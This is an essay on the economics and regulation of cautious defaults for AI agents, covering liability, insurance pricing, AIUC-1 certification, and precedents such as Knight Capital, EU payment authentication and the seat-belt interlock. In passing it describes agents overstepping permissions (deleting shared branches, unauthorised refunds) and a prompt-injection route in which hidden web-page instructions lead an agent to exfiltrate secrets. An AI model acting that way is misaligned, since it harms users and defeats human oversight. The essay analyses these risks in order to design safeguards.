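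A programmer whose agent keeps stopping needlessly can try another the same day, whereas a patient seldom changes hospitals over an extra scan, especially if an insurer pays for it. Competition therefore pushes agent vendors to loosen their defaults, and some amount of liability only offsets that pressure. Over-caution becomes more likely when the same strict rules bind every vendor, because users then cannot switch to a more permissive one.

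In principle, if a firm compensated users for each false denial as well as victims for each missed harm, it would weigh pL against (1 − p)c and have no reason to err toward blocking or allowing actions. But false denials are hard to prove, because nobody can be sure what a blocked action would have done, whereas a deleted database leaves evidence of what went wrong.

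## Can insurers reward the cautious firm?

A firm that loosens its agent's default saves work now and may face a lawsuit years later, or never. Insurance can bring that cost forward. An insurer that can see which default a firm uses can charge less for the safer one, and the firm gets the discount every year, whether or not anything goes wrong.

Suppose failing closed costs a firm $200,000 a year in lost work and cuts its expected insured losses from $300,000 to $100,000. Insurers add a loading to expected losses to cover expenses, capital and profit. With a loading of 30%, the premium falls from $390,000 to $130,000. The firm saves $260,000 in premiums, which is $60,000 more than it loses in work.

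That $60,000 comes entirely from the loading. Without the loading, the premium would fall by exactly what caution costs. The gain is real only if a safer customer is also cheaper to serve, for example because the insurer handles fewer claims and needs less capital.

A liability premium also reflects only the harm the firm would have had to pay for. If all the losses fell on outsiders and only one victim in four recovered anything, caution would cut expected insured losses from $75,000 to $25,000 and the premium by $65,000, far less than caution costs. Insurance passes on the pressure from liability but adds little to it. A firm with few assets also has little reason to buy cover for a loss it could never have paid.

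### What can the insurer check?

If the insurer can verify only half the difference between the two defaults, the discount falls to $130,000 and the cautious firm loses $70,000 a year. In this example, the discount covers the cost of caution only if the insurer can verify at least 77% of the difference.

Firms can easily report a setting that their staff don't use. A company might truthfully say that its coding agents need approval for risky commands, even though its staff often bypass the checks. Anthropic found that among Claude Code users, a quarter of sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that customers often answer insurers' questionnaires wrongly, through misunderstanding or deliberate misrepresentation. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial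 interest in more thorough checks.

An insurer that can't tell its customers apart has to charge them all the same. If half are fail-closed and half fail-open, the average expected loss is $200,000 and everyone pays $260,000, twice what the cautious firms' risk justifies. Some cautious firms then drop their cover, which raises the average loss and pushes the premium towards $390,000, a process economists call adverse selection.

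Trout and colleagues suggest getting the evidence from the companies that supply models, which could report which tools a customer's agents use, how often they take high-impact actions and whether human checkpoints work as intended. This would be similar to a device in a lorry that sends data on how its driver brakes. Some of the data already exists, since Anthropic counts bypassed sessions. Customers may not want their supplier to share it with their insurer, but a large enough discount could persuade them.

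### When cover makes a firm less careful

*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take more risk once someone else pays for the losses. In the example, a firm that has paid a fixed premium can switch to fail-open and recover work worth $200,000, while adding $200,000 to the insurer's expected losses.

One remedy is a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. If losses average $50,000 and switching to fail-open causes four more a year, a $20,000 deductible makes the firm pay $80,000 of the extra annual cost. Deductibles have much less effect when losses are rare and very large. Suppose the same expected losses came from a single $30 million accident, with a yearly chance of 1 in 300 under fail-closed and 1 in 100 under fail-open. Even a $1 million deductible would add only about $6,700 a year to the firm's expected cost of switching.

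An insurer can refuse to pay a claim if the firm had switched off its automated reviewer, which gives managers a strong reason to keep it on. But a single programmer's override could then leave the whole firm without cover, and if the firm can't pay, the victim gets nothing.

A condition can also demand too much caution. The insurer pays for missed harms but usually not for work lost to false denials, so it gains from every extra refusal. A discount leaves the decision to the firm. If failing closed would cost a firm $500,000 in lost work, it can turn down the $260,000 discount and stay fail-open, which is probably the better outcome.

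### One model, thousands of claims

Insurers rely on their customers having accidents at different times. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, so the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, a year with more than 20 losses will happen less than once every 500 years, and the insurer can manage with about $20 million in reserve. If holding that capital costs 5% a year, each firm's premium is about $11,000 before expenses.

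Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that it fails for everyone at once. The expected loss is still $10 million, but the insurer needs $1 billion on hand. Holding that capital costs $50 million a year, so the premium rises to about $60,000 per firm.

The real market is closer to the second case than insurers would like. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI inspection system that passes an entire defective production run, turning one faulty unit into thousands of identical claims.

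Firms that use the same vendor share its defaults as well as its models. If the vendor loosens its automated reviewer, the risk changes for every customer at once, including those whose insurers have just given them a discount for using the reviewer.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses that originate in the underlying model and cover those that result from the customer's setup. This split suits the pricing of defaults fairly well, since a customer usually decides what its agent may access. However, the two causes are hard to separate. If an agent deletes shared branches, for example, the model misread the request, but the customer also gave it permission to delete them. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that without detailed logs, such an exclusion only postpones the uncertainty until a claim is filed.

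### The market in late 2026

Most existing policies have no terms specific to AI, so they may cover its accidents by default. Trout and colleagues estimate that such "silent" cover accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Insurers have begun to remove this cover. Verisk, which writes the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional AI exclusions in January. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes these and a broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley.

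| Exclusion | Kind of policy | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| Verisk CG 40 48 | General liability | Only the personal and advertising injury |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
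| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors', professional and fiduciary liability | Claims over the use or development of AI, including a failure to spot AI content from a third party |

Verisk defines generative AI as a trained system able to create content or responses, including code, so the definition covers coding agents as well as image generators. But coding and office agents mostly damage data or cause financial losses, so exclusions in professional and cyber policies probably matter more to their users than exclusions in general liability policies.

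State regulators had approved more than 80% of the AI exclusions that insurers filed, according to Trout and colleagues, but approval doesn't mean that insurers are using them. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that by August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, and no replacement cover from insurers operating under the states' ordinary licensing rules. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described the exclusions as spreading through both general and professional liability policies.

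The cautious firm gets no discount under either silent cover or an exclusion. Under silent cover, it pays the same premium as a careless firm, and under an exclusion, neither firm is covered. An exclusion does at least end the moral hazard for any firm that can afford to pay for its own accidents.

Competition among insurers could soften the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expects some insurers to hesitate to add broad exclusions because they make a policy less attractive, and others to cover AI for an extra premium. But Trout and colleagues warn that competition for customers also makes it harder for underwriters (the staff who decide whom to cover and at what price) to insist on good controls.

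A firm can shop for a lenient insurer, as Chilean drivers did for lenient garages, but the insurer has to pay the resulting claims. If losses are rare, it could undercut stricter rivals for years before discovering the cost of its leniency.

Some specialist insurers sell coverage written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues call these policies expensive and often narrow, and estimate that the largest deployments will need ten to a hundred times as much coverage.

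### Does any policy price what an agent may do?

AIUC, which has raised $15 million (Fortune, 2025), comes closest to rewarding cautious firms. It publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, and insurers offer cover to companies certified under it. The voice-software company ElevenLabs says it was the first to have such a policy in force, after its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories.

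The AIUC-1 standard does cover permissions. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 filing to an international body of financial regulators, describes an agent that tries to issue an unauthorised refund. Under the standard, the company shows that the agent can use only approved tools and has rate or transaction limits, and that the system records each tool call. Outside testers try to provoke unauthorised actions at least every three months. Having a person approve sensitive actions is only a supplemental control, so a company can be certified without an ask-first default.

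The rule makes logging mandatory but protection against tampering optional, according to an unofficial copy, myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*. If insurance cover depends on the logs, a firm could delete the record of an override before making its claim.

At least one insurance policy depends on a standard that restricts what agents may do and requires logs. But no insurer appears to have published a premium that varies with an agent's permissions, and the ElevenLabs announcement gives no price.

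So far, the pricing exists mainly as proposals. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask whether an agent only recommends actions or also carries them out, and how often people override it. They also cite a "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three things: read untrusted material, see private data, and either communicate externally or make important changes. This stops an attacker who hides instructions in a web page from using the agent that reads it to find a secret and send it out. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes charging more for agents with greater freedom in sensitive work unless their owners add safeguards.

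*Insuring Every Action* (2026) goes further and prices each action before it runs. The contract sets a safe default and a risk budget, and each action the system allows uses part of that budget. Suppose the budget is $10,000 and a refund carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $50,000 loss. Each refund uses $50, or more if the estimate is cautious, so the agent can make at most 200 refunds before it has to fall back on the safe default. The budget would limit how far small risks build up over a long run, but someone still has to estimate the chance of a loss. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) works on that problem by turning records of agents' behaviour into the loss figures that insurance contracts need.

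AIUC's position is also awkward because it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and benefits when more companies want one. Accredited outside auditors do assess the other controls. AIUC discloses its interest and warns that relying on a few certifiers could produce "correlated false confidence".

### What cyber insurance achieved

Cyber insurers have tried to make their customers safer. Their best-known requirement is multi-factor authentication, in which users must give a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, so a stolen password isn't enough to log in. This has become an agreed minimum for cover, and insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

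The requirement spread late. Trout and colleagues believe that if reinsurers and oversight bodies had pressed for such minimums earlier, multi-factor authentication could have blunted the ransomware attacks that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021. That is plausible, though it is a judgement about what might have happened. The delay suggests that insurers gained the leverage to demand caution only after heavy losses.

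Most scholars doubt that cyber insurers do much to improve security. One reason is that insurance can encourage criminals, who may expect an insured victim to pay. This concern applies when someone attacks an agent through hidden instructions, but not when the agent deletes something by accident.

Trout and colleagues are more optimistic. They note that the gap in the share of premiums paid out in claims between the best and worst quarters of cyber insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They attribute much of this to better selection and advice. But ranking insurers by their results always produces a gap, and a year of large, unevenly spread claims would widen it even if every insurer were equally careful.

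In a German survey, insured firms' cyber losses reportedly grew by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. The insurers may have made their customers safer, or they may have turned away the firms that were becoming riskier.

Even good advice has limited effect when insurance covers little of the loss. Among businesses with cyber insurance, the policy covers only 28% of the losses in an average breach, so a premium discount reflects a small part of what better security saves.

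Multi-factor authentication was also easy for insurers to demand. They can check whether a firm has it, and it takes each user a few seconds, whereas a fail-closed default can interrupt work all day. Existing cyber requirements will not be enough for agents either. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to sell underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

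### The mill owners who insured each other

In 1835 Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, asked for a lower premium because he had improved the mill's fire protection. The insurer refused because it charged mills the same rate however well they were protected. Allen and other owners then founded a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. It inspected mills, accepted the well-protected ones and returned unspent premiums to its members. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, similarly sold inspections together with insurance against explosions.

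Several conditions made it easier for insurers to reward cautious mill owners. A fire destroyed the owner's property, so the premium reflected most of the harm. An inspector could see and test a pump, which would probably still be there a month later. Mills in different towns seldom caught fire together. Members also shared the savings, which gave them a reason to keep careless owners out.

Agents meet few of these conditions. Their settings can change in an afternoon, many of them share a model, and some of the harm falls on strangers. A mutual insurer owned by large companies that use agents might still work for damage to the members' own files, particularly if each member let the others inspect its logs.

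Insurers can share testing more easily. In 1894 American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, which was then a new fire hazard. No single insurer would have gained much by paying for tests that its rivals could use, but together they could afford them. The laboratory's mark became an informal condition of cover, and building codes later required certification for some products. AIUC-1 has a similar aim, but it is revised every quarter because AI agents change much faster than wiring did.

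When the harm fell on people other than the policyholder, insurers depended on the law to make the policyholder liable. Trout and colleagues credit insurers' inspectors and safety engineers with part of a 50% fall in American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945. By then, the states had clarified employers' liability and required employers to insure against it, so an employer with dangerous machines paid for the injuries through its premium. Someone whose data an agent leaks often has no comparable claim, and without one, an insurer has no reason to offer a discount for preventing the leak.

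## Which rules have kept cautious defaults alive, and which collapsed?

A government can require the cautious default, so that a careful firm doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit or an insurer's discount to reward it. In the two-firm customer game at s = 0.25, a firm gains 60 by going fail-open alone and 100 by following a rival that has already done so. If breaking the rule costs a firm more than 100 a year on average, fail-closed is more profitable whatever the rival does. A regulator that catches one violation in ten would have to fine the firm more than 1,000, which is two years' profit.

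A rule that requires every firm to keep a cautious default stops customers from moving to a permissive rival. But customers may dislike the safeguard as much as before, and they can still disable it or ask the legislature to repeal the rule. Rules for US stockbrokers and European payment firms have survived this pressure so far, while one for US carmakers lasted 14 months.

### Stockbrokers who skipped the check

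US stock exchanges admit only registered brokers as members, so everyone else trades under a broker's identifying code. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010), which regulates these markets, compares the code to a special pass. By 2010, some brokers were letting their fastest customers use their codes to send orders straight to an exchange with no checks, a practice known as "naked" access.

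Customers wanted naked access because checks take time. WatersTechnology's *Aite* cites an estimate of 4 to 8 milliseconds for a typical connection through a broker's own systems. A trader who reaches an out-of-date price a few milliseconds after a rival gets nothing.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites a report that naked access accounted for 38% of daily US share trading. Brokers were legally responsible for their customers' naked-access orders but could not stop them, and some relied on the customers' assurances. Other brokers had refused to offer naked access because they thought it too dangerous. The SEC worried that competition would force them to offer it anyway.

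Fast trading made mistakes expensive. In the SEC's example, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it places 120,000 orders worth $720 million. In September 2008, mistaken orders from a single firm had already driven Google's share price down by as much as 93%.

Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach a market. The checks must block any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that looks like a mistake. Brokers must control the checks themselves, but they may assign some to a customer that is also a registered broker. They must also review the system every year, and the chief executive must certify that it complies.

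The SEC tried to leave few ways around the rule. Its first draft did not cover private trading venues that admit customers who aren't brokers, but the SEC added them after several commenters pointed out the gap. The SEC also covered brokers' trading with their own money, despite objections that this was less risky. Otherwise a broker's own orders could have skipped checks that slowed its customers' orders. Even so, Adam Afshar, who ran an automated trading firm, told a conference reported by Markets Media that the rule could create a market in which "broker-dealers trade fast and customers trade slower". A customer's order still has to pass through another firm's systems, so he had a point.

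The SEC estimated that 1,375 brokers would spend a total of about $114 million to comply at first and $113 million a year after that, or roughly $82,000 a year each. Some commenters said the technology alone would cost one firm from $500,000 to more than $2 million a year. The SEC replied that most brokers already had most of the checks, which kept the average low. It also accepted that slower orders might reduce trading and hurt smaller firms.

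Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, studied the last part of the rule, which took effect in November 2011. They found that the checks slowed orders and drove out some strategies that depended on speed, but that trading became cheaper for everyone else. A dealer who offers to buy and sell shares can lose money when news breaks, because a fast trader may take the old price before the dealer changes it. Dealers cover these losses by charging all their customers a little more. Once the checks slowed the fast traders, dealers had more time to update their prices, so they lost less and passed all of the savings on to their customers.

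The SEC had counted slower orders as a cost of the rule, but they turned out to benefit most investors. The fast traders may also have lost less than they feared, because much of the harm from a delay comes from losing races to rivals who avoid it, and that part shrinks when every broker has to run the check. These findings concern the cost of trading, however, and don't measure how many accidents the checks prevented.

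### What Knight Capital had overlooked

On 1 August 2012, about eight months after the last part of the rule took effect, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of mistaken trading. Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong.

Knight had eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician installed new software on seven of them and missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a setting that switched the old function on. This function had once stopped when a counter showed that an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. As a result, the eighth server kept sending orders and turned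 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

Knight's unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others. If the two positions grew at a steady rate, their total passed $2 million within the first second.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error, but these were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Soon after the open, senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, which didn't display the limits, raised no alarm and could not stop an order. The default was fail-open because trading continued until a person stopped it. Knight had no written plan for such an emergency, and its engineers made things worse by removing the new software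 from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on the old function there as well.

The rule already required Knight to have automatic limits, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied it. Their review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned. The chief executive's March 2012 certificate mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is not what the rule asked for, and the chief executive didn't notice the error. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

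Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was 2.6% of what Knight had already lost, so the prospect of it can have given the firm little extra reason to avoid such an accident. Knight's orders also moved the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%, which gave some other traders better prices and others worse ones. Knight had no automatic stop even though it bore an unusually large share of the harm.

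Raising s would therefore have done little to prevent this accident. Knight's staff believed they were complying, and the rule left them to judge that. A test that fed a burst of duplicate orders through a copy of the software would probably have exposed the problem. The SEC also thought a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the event.

One accident is weak evidence that the rule was failing across the industry, because the public seldom hears about the bad orders that limits block. Knight's loss was about four times the industry's estimated yearly cost of compliance, but that comparison overstates the rule's benefit to society because much of the money went to those who traded against Knight.

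### European payments: low fraud earns fewer checks

When someone pays online in the European Union, the payment firm normally has to use multi-factor authentication, which the law calls *strong customer authentication*. This is a fail-closed default because the payment doesn't go through until the customer passes. An honest shopper who has left their phone in another room may give up, and the shop loses the sale.

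A payment firm can skip the extra check if it keeps fraud low. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, the relevant chapter of the rules, sets three conditions. The firm's fraud rate for that type of payment must be at or below a fixed limit, the amount must be below a matching ceiling, and an instant risk analysis must have found nothing suspicious about the payment. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets the limits:

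| Largest payment that can skip the check | Highest fraud rate allowed for cards | Highest fraud rate allowed for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

According to the European Banking Authority, a firm needs a card fraud rate of 0.06% or less to skip the check on a €250 card payment. This exemption does not cover payments above €500, however low the firm's fraud rate. Separate exemptions cover payments below €30 and payments to people or firms the customer has marked as trusted.

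The fraud-rate limits tighten as payments get larger, as the formula for when refusing is worthwhile would suggest. A firm exactly at the 0.13% limit for €100 card payments would expect to lose 13 cents to fraud on a payment of that size, and a firm at the €250 limit would expect to lose 15 cents on a €250 payment. These two limits therefore allow about the same expected loss on the largest payments they cover, while the €500 limit allows only 5 cents.

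Suppose a shop makes a profit of 20 cents on each euro of sales, and its payment firm has a fraud rate of 0.13%. If the extra check stopped all the fraud but made more than 0.65% of honest shoppers give up, the lost profit would exceed the fraud prevented. At a fraud rate of 0.5%, the check would be worthwhile unless more than 2.5% gave up. Skipping the check therefore makes more sense for firms with little fraud, which are the firms the exemption covers.

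The exemption also leads firms to compete on preventing fraud. Like the firms in the customer game, a European payment firm attracts business by interrupting people less, but it has to keep fraud down to do that. A firm with a card fraud rate of 0.05% can skip the extra step at checkout for many payments up to €250. A rival at 0.2% can't use the exemption, so it has a reason to get better at detecting fraud.

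This incentive is strongest near a limit. A firm at 0.14% gains a lot from a small improvement, while one at 0.5% may decide that the exemption is out of reach. A firm's average can also hide high fraud at some shops. If 95% of its card payments by value have a fraud rate of 0.05% and the other 5% have a rate of 1%, its overall rate is just under 0.1%. It can then skip the check on payments up to €100 that the risk analysis doesn't flag, even at the shops with 1% fraud. Firms report their own fraud rates, which is why the Commission wanted auditors to examine how they measure them.

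The rule's survival is much easier to establish than its net benefit. Firms skip the check mainly on payments that already look safe, so a simple comparison of checked and unchecked payments will understate how much fraud it prevents. Counting every abandoned purchase as a false denial overstates the check's cost, because some of the people who give up are thieves, and some honest shoppers come back later or buy the same thing elsewhere.

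### Who pays when a thief gets through?

Banks have their own reasons to be careful with the exemption. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) describes a customer of a Polish bank who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a fake version of her bank's website, she entered her login details, and the thief took about €700. The bank refused to refund her because it thought she had been grossly negligent.

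On 15 October 2026, the court ruled that a bank has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent. The bank can refuse only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and tells the national authority why. Otherwise it has to pay first, then prove the customer's negligence to recover the money. The bank therefore bears nearly all of the loss from this kind of fraud at first, and its share falls only if it wins its claim.

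The European Union has been revising these rules, and the extra check has survived. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that member states' ambassadors approved a compromise in April. According to Mondaq's *EU Reaches Compromise on PSD3 and PSR*, the text keeps strong customer authentication and gives more detail on how the exemptions apply. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the new regulation and an accompanying directive on 29 October by 27 votes to 0.

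The new regulation would also make it harder for a bank to leave customers with a loss because they had approved the payment. Berryman (2026) explains in *The monitoring you have to prove* that a card issuer would have to refund a payment if it could not show the customer that its fraud monitoring had run, even if the customer had passed the extra check.

According to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR Final Compromise Texts Published*, most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. That can't be before August 2028. The fraud limits in the table could still change. *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026* (Sartor and Orban, 2026) lists new technical standards, including criteria for the exemptions, as due a year after the regulation enters into force.

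### The car that would not start

In the early 1970s, fewer than a third of American drivers wore seat belts. The national road safety agency, NHTSA, wanted carmakers to fit airbags or other protection that worked without the driver's help. From January 1972 it let them install a warning light and buzzer instead, and nearly all did. Drivers soon learned to silence the buzzer by fastening the belt behind the seat or tying a knot in it.

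When airbags fell behind schedule, NHTSA required new cars from 15 August 1973 to have a stronger safeguard, an *interlock* that prevented the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) explains that the driver had to sit down before fastening the belt, so drivers could no longer get around the system by leaving the belt fastened behind them.

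The interlock raised belt use sharply. Observers at 138 sites in six parts of the country found drivers wearing belts in 59% of cars with the interlock and in 28% of the previous year's cars, which had only the buzzer. A government survey in 19 cities put the figures at 67% and 28%.

A rough calculation suggests that fastening seat belts was worth the trouble. More than 56,000 people had died on American roads in the previous year, according to President Gerald Ford's *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments* (1974). If half of them were in cars, and belts would have saved half of those, belts would have saved about 14,000 people. If Americans made 140 billion car trips a year and took five seconds to fasten a belt on each, they would have spent about 194 million hours a year doing it. That is about 14,000 hours, or 19 months, for each life saved.

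A driver who made 1,000 trips a year, however, would hardly ever see the interlock prevent anything, because the same assumptions imply one death for every 2.5 million trips. Nearly every refusal was a false denial. The car also refused to start for an unbelted driver who only wanted to run the engine or move it a few feet. Many people found the belts confining and uncomfortable, and in a 1978 survey many of those who did not wear them thought they were dangerous.

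Many owners disconnected or bypassed the interlock, and belt use in these cars declined. Even in the two surveys, between 33% and 41% of drivers were unbelted in cars that were not supposed to start unless the driver's belt was fastened. Some had presumably unfastened their belts after setting off, although that triggered an alarm.

NHTSA had some warning that owners would disconnect the seat-belt interlock. The only test it funded before introducing the interlock used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock and about 50% with a buzzer, a difference that was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car. Rental cars were also a poor guide to what owners would do. Buzzers had raised belt use a good deal in rental cars but had no detectable effect in privately owned ones, probably because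 people seldom tamper with a car they have borrowed for a few days.

Owners also complained to Congress, which ended the requirement in October 1974. U.S. Congress' *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974) gave the government 60 days to rewrite its standard. The new standard could not require an interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key, and it could not let carmakers comply by using either one.

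NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light and chime that lasted four to eight seconds. In a test at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers wore belts in rental cars with this reminder, compared with 12.8% in cars without one. A light that stayed on until the driver fastened the belt, combined with a check on the order of events, worked better in the same test. The Board found no scientific basis for the four-to-eight-second duration, but the requirement was still in force in 2004.

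Belt use eventually rose, reaching 75% in 2002, mainly because states passed laws that fined people for not wearing belts. Carmakers lobbied hard for these laws. In 1984 the federal government had told them it might drop its requirement for automatic protection, such as airbags, if belt laws covered two-thirds of the population by April 1989. The states missed that target, but most passed laws anyway. Enforcement seems to have mattered too. In 2002, belt use was 80% in states where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted and 69% in the others, although these states may have differed in other ways.

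The law still reflects the 1974 backlash. The U.S. Code section *Nonuse of safety belts* bars federal standards from requiring an interlock. Congress loosened the ban in 2012 by removing its limit on buzzers, which appears in the earlier text reproduced by govinfo.

### Comparing the three rules

| | US stockbrokers | European payments | Seat-belt interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the rule bind all rivals? | Yes, including brokers' own trading | Yes | Yes, for new cars |
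| Who felt each false denial? | Traders, mostly as a short delay | Shoppers, and shops that lost a sale | Unbelted drivers |
| Could good performance earn relief? | No | Yes, for payments up to €500 | No |
| Could users defeat it? | Hardly, since brokers had to control the checks | Hardly, though thieves could trick them | Yes, by disconnecting it |
| Was the harm visible? | Yes, within minutes of a large error | Yes, as money missing from an account | Rarely to any one driver |
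| What happened? | The rule survived, despite gaps at Knight | The 2026 revision kept it | Congress ended it after 14 months |

A cautious default can collapse even when it binds every competitor. No driver could buy a new car without a seat-belt interlock, so carmakers had no reason to fear losing sales to a more permissive rival, but customers opposed it. The rule collapsed even though it was working and belt use had doubled.

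The stockbrokers' rule shows that a rule can last without offering relief for good performance. It may have needed relief less than the European rule did, because its checks took milliseconds and delayed only a small group of professionals. Many brokers also wanted the rule because they had already refused to offer naked access or already ran the checks. No comparable group of carmakers or drivers seems to have defended the interlock.

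The interlock differed from the other two rules in several ways, any of which could explain why it failed. Users could disconnect it, millions of voters encountered it directly, they rarely saw the harm it prevented, and it mostly protected people from their own choices. Even with only yes-or-no answers, the table's first five questions allow 32 combinations, and the three cases cover three of them.

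All three rules bound every competitor, so comparing them can't show what would have happened to a rule that bound only some. The growth of naked access before 2010 suggests that voluntary caution was hard to sustain, but that evidence comes from one market. The cases are also well known partly because of how they turned out, so a fair test would have to include lesser-known rules.

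## What could regulation require of AI agents?

By December 2026, the US Congress had passed no general law on AI agents, and the European Union's AI Act did not require most agents to ask before acting. Legislators have mostly written rules for particular uses of AI or for the most capable models. Few of these rules deal with what an agent may do by default.

### Rules and drafts in December 2026

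Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Their makers must design them so that a person can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding or reversing a decision or stopping the system. The article also includes a warning about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Firms that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

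Most of these duties don't require a fail-closed default, because an agent that acts freely until somebody presses a stop button could meet them. Article 14 does require one for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Most coding and office agents will still fall outside these duties, because the Act classifies a system by its intended use. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue in *Designing Loyalty* that such categories suit agents poorly, since an agent can move between many kinds of data and make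 decisions that its user can't see or reverse.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US proposals for the most advanced models. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in July, since revised | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
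| What a developer needs before release | No general approval | The regulator's approval | A model that meets government safety standards |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

MONITOR is a fail-closed rule for releases, because a model stays off the market until the regulator clears it. FRONTIER is closer to fail-open, since a release goes ahead unless the government steps in. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a draft bill that Anthropic has pitched to lawmakers would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt.

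None of these bills would decide whether an agent may delete a shared branch. SAFE would affect the economics of that question most directly, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In the earlier example, where strangers suffered 6 of every 8 units of harm, full liability to the strangers would raise s to at least 0.75, well above the 0.5 at which failing closed becomes the more profitable default. If only one stranger in four recovered anything, liability would add less than 0.2 to s.

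SAFE would also let the regulator require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development. Its sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

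A separate draft, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, does deal with agents directly. It would have their providers register with the Federal Trade Commission, which would keep a list of those that meet basic privacy and security standards.

Official guidance can be more specific because it binds nobody. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), commissioned by the Australian government, describes who can control agents that deal with one another. A single firm can govern all the agents in its own claims department. In a marketplace shared with other firms, it depends on rules the firms have agreed on, and on the open internet there may be no common authority. The paper makes no policy recommendations, but it shows why a firm's cautious default protects it less as its agents deal with more outsiders.

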